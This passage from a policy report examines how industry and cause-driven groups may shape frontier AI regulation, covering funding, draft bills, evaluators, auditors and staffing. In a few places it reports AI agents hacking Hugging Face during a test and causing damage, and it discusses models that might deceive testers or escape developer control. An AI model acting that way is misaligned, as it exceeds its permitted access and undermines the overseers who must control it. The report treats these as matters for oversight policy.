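A testing body could ban all departing staff from lobbying for a year or two, and reserve longer employment bans for the few people who sign off on conclusions about a particular company. It could also require all staff to declare job talks and immediately give up any related work. The rules need enforcing, and one expert in Wei and colleagues' study thought that government ethics offices often know too little about the AI industry to recognise a conflict of interest. Better pay would help too, though no government is likely to match what the developers offer.

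### Money

A body that takes money from companies may fear losing it, and the money may come with conditions. The sums that expert bodies receive directly from AI developers are still small. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on making AI systems behave as intended, began in July 2025 with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its backers. OpenAI joined in February 2026 with about £5.6 million.

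OpenAI's gift is less than a tenth of the institute's annual budget and pays for outside research, so the institute could easily survive without it. The gift may matter more to the researchers who receive grants. Interviewees raised the industry's influence over academics, who often depend on companies for computing power as well as money, in ten of the interviews by Wei and colleagues. Some interviewees thought companies did not need to change anybody's mind, because they could support researchers who already agreed with them.

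The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. A sponsor can get this result without altering any data, by choosing a weak comparison treatment or funding only the trials it expects to succeed. An institute that distributes company money can prevent similar bias in AI research by choosing the projects itself and publishing all the results.

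The FDA is an example of a regulator that depends on industry for its budget. Drug companies have paid it fees since 1992, and by one estimate from 2022 these fees pay for 65% of its work, according to the AI Now Institute. The agency negotiates the terms with the industry every five years, and companies receive regular reports on how it has used the money and whether it has met its deadlines. AI Now thinks this gives the companies leverage over the agency.

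Research on the results is divided. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the deadlines that came with the fees. They found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to later have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

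The deadlines also brought useful drugs to patients sooner. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster access in the early years of the fees saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs the agency approved in this period and later withdrew took away at most 56,000 years.

If both studies are right, the fees made some approvals worse but left the public better off overall. That would be weak capture at most, and even that would be hard to prove, because patients' groups had also campaigned for faster approvals. The studies give little evidence that regulators are lenient with companies out of gratitude for their money. Carpenter's results suggest that the deadlines were the problem, and a legislature can collect fees without letting companies negotiate deadlines in return.

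An AI regulator could safely take money from developers if the law fixed the amount and the companies had no say in how the regulator spent it. A compulsory levy is safer than a gift because a dissatisfied company can't stop paying it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority raises its whole budget from the firms it regulates. Letting a company choose and pay its own auditor is riskier because the company can switch to another one.

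### Drafting

Some companies draft legislation and offer it to legislators. In 2013 the New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a congressional bill to loosen the rules on derivatives. Matching text is strong evidence of influence because it identifies the author. It doesn't show whether the bill was bad for the public, since a bank's lawyers may also write sensible clauses.

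Legislators rely most on bills drafted by outside groups when they have little help of their own. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) found that state legislators with fewer resources for developing policy were more likely to use model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a business-backed group. Few legislatures employ anyone who could draft a law on frontier models from scratch, so they are likely to be receptive to drafts from AI companies.

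#### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), the bill would have applied to developers that met a $500 million revenue threshold and whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train, and it would have let a court block a model for 45 days.

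Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill set narrow conditions for blocking a model. The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and it would have had to make its case to a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

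Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft bill represented the proposals in the company's June framework. Readers can check this claim by comparing the framework with the accounts of the draft by Stanciuc and by Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

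| Subject | June framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications of evaluators | Government publishes standards and explores licensing | Evaluators certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department |
| Choice and payment of evaluators | Options include official ratings, random assignment and pooled funding | The company may pay, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result |
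| Blocking a model | A range of options, from orders by an agency to lawsuits only | Only a federal court can do it, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Updating the rules | An agency reviews who is covered at least once a year and may help keep guidance current | The Commerce Department can never set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
| State laws on frontier AI | They survive unless federal law matches or exceeds the framework's strongest measures | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

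The spokesperson was partly right, because the court procedure was among the framework's options. But when the framework offered a stronger and a weaker option, the draft usually took the weaker one. The draft went further on state laws and contradicted the framework, because it would have overridden them without the strong federal regime that the framework set as a condition.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered critics of the draft. Cimino said that legislators had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and that its thresholds came from existing California law. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so a court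 should apply a meaningful standard, as courts do for urgent dangers at work. He accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government could never use the power, and he promised to revise the language on state laws.

The worry about abuse is reasonable. A government that can stop a model on its own authority can also punish a company it dislikes. Even Hashim, who strongly criticised the draft, describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions on companies' security than the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill in Congress at the time.

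But critics had good answers on the details. Mowshowitz pointed out that a court can act on an urgent workplace danger before notifying the employer, and argued that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and defend the decision afterwards. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that the draft required the court to weigh the harm a blocking order would do, but did not mention the harm of leaving the model in use. Worry about abuse of power would not by itself explain that omission.

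In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had not read the legislative text and that his staff had gone beyond their task by turning ideas into a complete document. He also called its language on state laws too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said the company's position on regulation had not changed.

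This is clear evidence of an attempt to influence the law, but capture requires policy to have moved away from the public interest, and Congress did not pass the draft. If it had, the case against the company would have been unusually strong, because a critic could have used Anthropic's own framework to define the public interest and judged the law by it. The influence would also have been hard to see later, because the law itself would have denied the Commerce Department the power to set standards, and no one would have needed to influence the department directly.

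OpenAI, like Anthropic, has been more precise about limits on government than about how oversight would work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed the federal framework that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's. It found that OpenAI had specified the override of state laws in far more detail than how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing.

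#### The EU code of practice

The Commission invited European and American AI companies to take part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Many other groups also took part, but the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that model developers had attended special workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while other participants had much less opportunity to speak.

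Developers would have to carry out the tests, so they had information that the drafters needed. But the same meetings also gave them a chance to argue for weaker duties, which some companies clearly wanted. Executives at Google and Meta criticised the drafts in public, and Meta's Joel Kaplan called the requirements unworkable.

The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies would have to assess, but by the third draft, in March 2025, risks to fundamental rights were on a list for optional consideration. Several members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the AI Act protested. This case meets more of the standard of proof than any other in this section, because the change is documented, would reduce companies' work, and happened during a period of open lobbying.

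The evidence still does not show that company influence shaped the code. The drafters could argue that the Act reserves the strictest duties for dangers specific to the most capable models, and that discrimination is not one of them because ordinary recruitment software can discriminate too. The companies also responded to the code differently. Anthropic says it advocated for the code, and it signed the final version along with OpenAI and Google, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta would have had little reason to refuse if the industry had dictated the code.

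The best safeguard against influence through drafting is to make it visible. Legislators and expert bodies could publish every text that a company gives them and explain which passages they adopted and why. Politico's leak had much the same effect, and within four days Anthropic had promised to rewrite part of its bill. Publication would need to come early, because the first draft usually determines what later debate is about. Legislators would also need money for independent drafting staff, or they would have no alternative to the company's text.

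## Who checks the models

Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which Hashim judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, would have let a developer choose and pay the evaluator of its own models. Other American proposals would assign evaluation to government employees, private verifiers licensed by the government, or a body run by the industry.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who can stop a release |
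|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | The government | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | The government, which decides what to publish | A minister or regulator, if the law allows it |
| Government-approved private verifiers | Usually the company, from a list of licensed verifiers | Usually the company | The government and the company | A minister, regulator or court |
| Auditor hired by the company | The company | The company | The company, unless a contract or law requires more | The company |
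| Self-regulatory organisation | The industry body | Its member companies | The industry body and usually its government supervisor | The industry body, if members must obey it |

Most of these checkers can't stop a release, so they rely on others to act on their reports. The choice of checker still matters a great deal, because a minister or judge usually knows little about a model beyond what is in the report.

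### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

#### The SAFE AI Act

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The US centre could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities. The sponsors'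 outline also includes civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Testing before internal use would cover cases like the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents caused damage during a test. But most of the measures would start only 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, the evaluators would start around the end of 2028. Only the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

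Evaluators who work inside a company can follow a model for months and notice if the company changes it after a test. But they may come to think like the company's staff. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim reported that its staff had deferred too readily to the banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits this problem by moving them to another site after at most seven years. An AI regulator would probably have to rotate its evaluators much more often, although each new evaluator would need time to learn the company's systems.

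#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December to create a licensing system under which companies could not release advanced models without approval. Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. His bill would rely on private verification organisations to test models.

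Any system of checks before release needs a rule for what happens when a check isn't finished in time. The federal framework that OpenAI published in June would make evaluation by the US centre compulsory, but a company could release its model if the centre missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore bind companies only as far as the centre could keep pace, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under a licensing system, the company must wait until the check is finished. That is safer for the public, but it gives companies a strong reason to lobby for deadlines, and Carpenter's research on drug approvals suggests that deadlines can lead to worse decisions.

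Either rule works badly if the government has too few staff. *Check Before Launch*, a paper by the American think tank Third Way, puts the US centre's budget at $15 million and calls it too small for systematic assessment. It argues that even private verifiers would depend on a properly funded centre.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and would set no binding federal safety standards. Trahan introduced the first version in July with Republican Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised version. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how private checking might work and contains two very different kinds of check.

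Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years would hire an auditor every year to report whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. A company with a weak framework could pass every audit by following it. Each company would receive its report first and have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough, and would cover the company's internal use of its models as well as releases. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the company at the same time, which would make it harder for the company to delay or soften bad news before officials see it.

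Under the July text, verifiers would judge a company's policies, monitoring and safeguards by methods the verifiers themselves had proposed. A careless verifier might only read documents and interview managers, though a careful one would surely test the models too. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on an earlier draft, compared this kind of verification to a crash test, which is too generous to the July text.

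Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, which would let verification methods change as quickly as the models. However, the July text covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the regulator could raise this threshold but not lower it. As training became more efficient, equally dangerous models would fall below the threshold, and only Congress could change the law to cover them again.

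The verifiers would also have very few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a network of private assessors built from scratch. A verifier with one or two clients could go out of business if it lost one. Having more clients wouldn't entirely solve this problem. The accountancy firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, and still approved accounts that turned out to be false.

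### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to hire auditors without waiting for Congress. They signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 and agreed on deadlines in December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have a committee of independent board members review its compliance.

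The companies agreed the dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

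President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company can choose a sympathetic auditor, give it a narrow task and replace it the following year. The accord could still do some good. It should give more people experience of auditing frontier companies before a law requires audits. A company that kept its auditor away from important evidence would also face embarrassing questions if the auditor resigned.

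### An industry-run regulator

Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows this model from chairing the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Almost every firm that sells securities to the public has to belong, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. The Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

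In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body that relies on peer pressure. Its teams inspect every plant and give it a grade, which chief executives see but the public does not. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argued that the system worked because an accident at any plant would have threatened the whole industry.

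Rees also showed that the institute needed a government regulator behind it. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then sent a scathing assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

AI companies share some of the utilities' fear, since a disaster at one developer could bring harsh rules for all of them. But most utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies and lost nothing by helping each other with safety. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one that reveals a weakness in its model may lose a sale. Six companies could also write standards that only they could afford to meet, as Stigler would have expected.

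An industry body could be useful for sharing reports of accidents and near misses, because members benefit from each other's honesty. It would be a poor choice for deciding whether a member may release a profitable model, unless a regulator could see the body's evidence and overrule its decisions.

### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensing private verifiers owes much to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor. They wanted to combine a government's authority with the speed of private firms. Their system has four steps:

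1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods would achieve this result.
3. Every AI company has to buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules.
4. The government measures the results and takes away the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Private regulators would compete for customers by finding cheaper and less intrusive ways to reach the target. They might attract better engineers by paying more than a government does. But they could also compete by being lenient, and Clark and Hadfield relied on the fourth step to prevent this.

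That step works well for car accidents, which a government can count, but badly for catastrophes. If a careless regulator raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, there is still about a 90% chance that its record will look perfect after ten years. The government would need another way to tell good regulators from bad ones, such as testing the same models itself.

#### How to pay a private regulator

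*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, uses evolutionary game theory to study how to pay private regulators. In its model, companies and regulators gradually copy whatever strategy earns the most. The paper finds that paying regulators a bounty for each company they catch behaving unsafely could easily fail, because companies learn how thorough their regulator is and adjust their behaviour. It recommends "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays the regulator unless the government finds that the regulator missed something it should have caught.

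An example with invented figures shows why the difference matters. Suppose a thorough regulator spends $2 million more than a superficial one. Companies behave well under the thorough regulator because they know it would catch them if they didn't. Under the superficial one they cut corners, and it catches them 40% of the time. The government offers $10 million.

| Payment rule | Thorough regulator earns | Superficial regulator earns |
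|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −$2 million, because it has nobody to catch | $4 million on average |
| Payment unless the regulator missed something | $8 million | $4 million on average |

With bounties, the thorough regulator loses money because its work has succeeded. With vigilant incentives, it earns twice as much as its careless competitor.

This assumes that the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only a share *q* of them, the superficial regulator earns 10 × (1 − 0.6*q*) million dollars on average. Being thorough then earns more only if *q* is more than one third. If *q* is one fifth, the superficial regulator earns $8.8 million and the thorough one earns $8 million.

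Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company ignored. A June draft included a liability shield for verifiers, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A shield might persuade more firms to take on the work, but it would also remove a penalty for doing it carelessly.

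Bova and colleagues' model contains no data about real regulators, and it simplifies their motives, since many people would do thorough work for the sake of their reputation or conscience. But its main lesson is convincing because it doesn't depend on the exact figures. A government that hires private regulators still needs someone to find out what they miss.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the western Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants have to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. In a randomly chosen group of about half, the researchers made four changes:

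- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements without warning;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

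The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. Their skill and equipment were the same, so incentives must explain most of the difference. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread between plants), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

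This is unusually strong evidence that auditors who depend on a company will mislead its regulator. It is a strong argument against making the White House accord permanent, and against the part of the FRONTIER Act that lets a company choose its own verifier. The bill forbids payments that depend on an auditor's findings, but the hope of being hired again the next year could have been enough to make the Gujarat auditors skew their results.

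The experiment is less informative about which of the four changes an AI regulator should copy, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. An engineer can check a chimney reading with a second probe, but two honest testers could spend a month on the same model and disagree because one thought of a better attack. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors, and AI has few.

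A central fund for AI evaluators would work as well with five developers as with five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Companies could pay into the fund in proportion to their revenue, without a say in who receives the money. This would cost about as much as letting companies hire their own auditors, so the main obstacle is likely to be political.

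### Boeing and delegated certification

A regulator can also delegate checks to the manufacturer's own staff, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

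American law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid and managed the employees who did this for the 737 MAX. The FAA handed over more of the work as the project went on, and eventually delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did such work said they had experienced undue pressure, the House Transportation Committee reported in 2020.

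Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in 2016, after the FAA had begun its review. Some of the agency's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training did not, so they were assessing a weaker system than the one on the finished aircraft. The same thing could easily happen with AI, because a company can alter a model's training, tools or safeguards in the days between a test and a launch. A checker should confirm that the released version is the one it tested, and repeat the important tests if it isn't.

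Delegation was only one cause of the failure. The FAA itself decided how much training pilots needed, and in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the agency about MCAS while it was making that decision. An official with full authority can still decide badly when given false information. American airliners had also become extremely safe while the FAA delegated much of its work for decades, so the crashes don't show that delegation always fails.

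Congress kept the system after the crashes. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work and bars companies from interfering with them. In 2019 the agency's acting head estimated that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

The argument from cost is much weaker for frontier AI. There are only a few developers, and even several times the UK AI Security Institute's budget would be tiny compared with what they spend on development. Expertise is a better reason to delegate, because a company's engineers know its models best. But a regulator can question those engineers, and require them to answer truthfully, without giving them the power to approve their employer's product.

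### Dividing the work

The case for government testers is strong for the most dangerous abilities, because some of the tests need secret information. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to government testing. Its evaluators would be public employees working inside a private company, the reverse of Boeing's staff acting for the FAA. They would not have to worry about losing the company as a client, though they might still hope for a job there.

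Private verifiers suit higher-volume, less secret work, such as checking a company's security, its incident records and whether it follows its own procedures. The government could assign them to companies and pay them from a central fund. Third Way's point about the US centre applies here too, because the centre's staff would have to repeat some of the verifiers' work.

Suppose a verifier falsifies ten of the 40 test results in its report. If government testers repeat four randomly chosen tests, they have about a 70% chance of picking at least one false result, which would worry most verifiers. But if the verifier falsifies only one result, perhaps the one that would have stopped the launch, the chance falls to 10%.

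Government testers should therefore use their judgement, and always repeat the results on which a release depends. Another experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), supports this. Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The regulator's inspectors had been better at finding the worst polluters because they already knew roughly where to look.

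## Influence by cause-driven groups

Governments need testers who can repeat a verifier's work, and some of the first in AI came through a fairly small network of people who took up the subject because they feared a catastrophe. Rules designed to limit companies' influence do little about this kind of influence. A cooling-off period won't deter someone who isn't hoping for a job in industry, and requiring officials to sell their shares doesn't change their beliefs.

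### How conviction fills an expert body

Suppose 40 people in a country know how to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and one foundation paid to train 30 of them. An agency that hires ten of the 40 purely on merit will, on average, get seven or eight from the foundation's programme. Most of the agency's experts may then share assumptions that none of them thinks to question, but this isn't capture, because nobody has steered the agency.

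In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community, based on its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found that close-knit networks and shared jargon gave the community influence, and that its members risked all thinking alike. They also noted how much influence this relatively small group had over policy.

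Olson's theory of collective action would predict that a very rich donor helps a cause-driven group. Most people won't pay to campaign for a benefit that everyone shares, but one billionaire who cares about it can pay for the whole campaign.

The group can also affect which risks count as serious, without suppressing anything. A team of biosecurity specialists will produce evidence about pathogens and none about whether a welfare office's software treats Black claimants unfairly. After three years, the danger from pathogens will look much better documented than the danger of unfair treatment, and the next budget will probably reflect that.

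### The charge in London

In 2023, when Sunak's taskforce was recruiting, critics first accused catastrophic-risk groups of dominating British policy. Several of the taskforce's advisers had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members think preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the best ways to do that. The movement's largest funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

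The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, traced these ties in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). By its count, the researcher David Krueger had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies, though it did not say what the money was for. In 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, another member, Paul Christiano, worked for OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director. By 2023 that director was advising Christiano's research centre, which partnered with the British government for the Bletchley summit.

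The article is hostile in tone and documents connections without identifying a decision they changed. It also objects to commercial ties, such as the investment by two founders of DeepMind in Matt Clifford's company, so it is hard to say which kind of influence, if either, was present. But the government department responsible should have been able to explain how its conflict-of-interest policy worked in practice, and it did not.

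The taskforce's priorities are better evidence of outside influence than its members' friendships. The taskforce concentrated on frontier models, and before the summit many people worried that the government was leaning too far towards the existential-risk camp. But the summit's programme left plenty of room for other subjects, according to GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*. The institute's founding priorities in 2023 also included bias and other effects on society. A network that controlled the agenda would have had little need to include bias, which a minister removed from the list in 2025.

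### Fellowships in Washington

The American dispute was largely about who pays the staff. Under a 1970 law, non-profits can pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in Congress or the administration. The Horizon Institute for Public Service uses this arrangement to place technical specialists in government for a year or two. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, Open Philanthropy was its first funder and had already been paying for similar placements. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records that Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 in January 2022 for fellowships in AI and biosecurity policy, and that some of the money went to the organisations that hosted the fellows.

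The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress, six with Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the defence and commerce departments. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, told the Examiner that fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on policies in which their funders had a stake. Horizon replied that it took no policy positions, that its fellows and donors held a range of views, and that the host offices directed the fellows' work. Some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

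The effects of a fellowship can outlast its funding. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page that recommends Horizon to donors, reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. An organisation would hope for this result whether it was trying to fix a shortage of technical staff or to plant sympathisers.

The Washington Examiner's main example doesn't show whether the fellowship influenced legislation. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill giving American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour that policy, but so do many people who worry about China's military. Banks's office didn't answer when the paper asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Proving influence would require an earlier draft or a memo showing what the fellow changed.

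### The appointment at the US centre

In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the new US centre, had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Christiano. They feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the centre's objectivity. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources, one of whom alleged that NIST had rushed the hiring, and it named nobody who had resigned.

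Christiano was well qualified. He had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and helped develop the standard method of training them on human feedback. METR, one of the few organisations that test frontier models independently, began as a team at his research centre. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on biological, chemical and nuclear dangers that the president had ordered. Kaushik also understood why scientists at a measurement agency were uneasy about evaluating hypothetical risks. The Commerce Department confirmed the appointment that April.

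VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* reports that members of Congress from both parties had objected the previous December that NIST was planning research grants for the centre without announcing a competitive process. They were particularly concerned about a partnership with RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism. The complaint about process was more useful than the complaint that a candidate has the wrong philosophy, which an agency can't do much about and would set a bad precedent by trying to address. An agency can answer the complaint about process by advertising the grant and publishing its criteria.

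### Did events prove them right?

In 2023, a government that wanted to know whether a model could deceive its testers would have struggled to find experts with no ties to the groups that had paid for such research, because hardly anyone else had studied such risks. If it had excluded everyone with those ties, it would have been left mostly with the AI companies' own staff.

Later events made the subject look much less hypothetical. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its AI training for two weeks and some of its largest training runs for longer. It also judged that its unreleased model Astra posed "critical" cybersecurity risks, Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Hacking and loss of control were on the British institute's original list.

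This is strong evidence that governments were right to hire people who understood these dangers. It is weaker evidence for the network's most extreme fear, human extinction, since an AI system can escape from a test without being able to cause extinction. It has no bearing on whether discrimination deserved less attention, because a group that is right about its own subject can still crowd out people with valid concerns about other subjects.

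### The same questions for everyone else

Opponents of regulation also have convictions, money and allies in government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, alleged that Open Philanthropy had funded a global campaign with "propaganda money". As evidence, according to Fortune (2025), he cited polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. The polling can't show what effect the grants had, because the two countries differ in too many other ways.

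Sacks could bring his views into government through his White House post, without needing a fellowship. He too had a list of risks he considered important, with losing to China and the centralisation of AI near the top. He may well hold these views sincerely, and his friends in venture capital would also profit from lighter rules.

Rights groups mostly lack that kind of access. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious but criticizes the "outsized resources" going to effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. But a regulator staffed entirely from rights groups would also have blind spots, and might examine recruitment software thoroughly without ever checking whether a model could escape from a test.

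Two coalition letters from autumn 2026 show what different causes want from a regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate in September, and representatives of ten British organisations wrote to Andy Burnham in November.

| | Letter to the US Senate, 16 September | Letter to Andy Burnham, 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories include | Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Institute for Family Studies | Big Brother Watch, Privacy International, JUSTICE |
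| Main concern | Catastrophic and possibly existential risks | Discrimination, privacy and the lack of a remedy |
| Systems covered | Advanced AI | AI of every kind, with no exemptions that weaken rights |
| Main demands | Binding standards set by government, compulsory independent audits, survival of stronger state laws | Duties at every stage of development and use, bans on some technologies, an independent oversight body |

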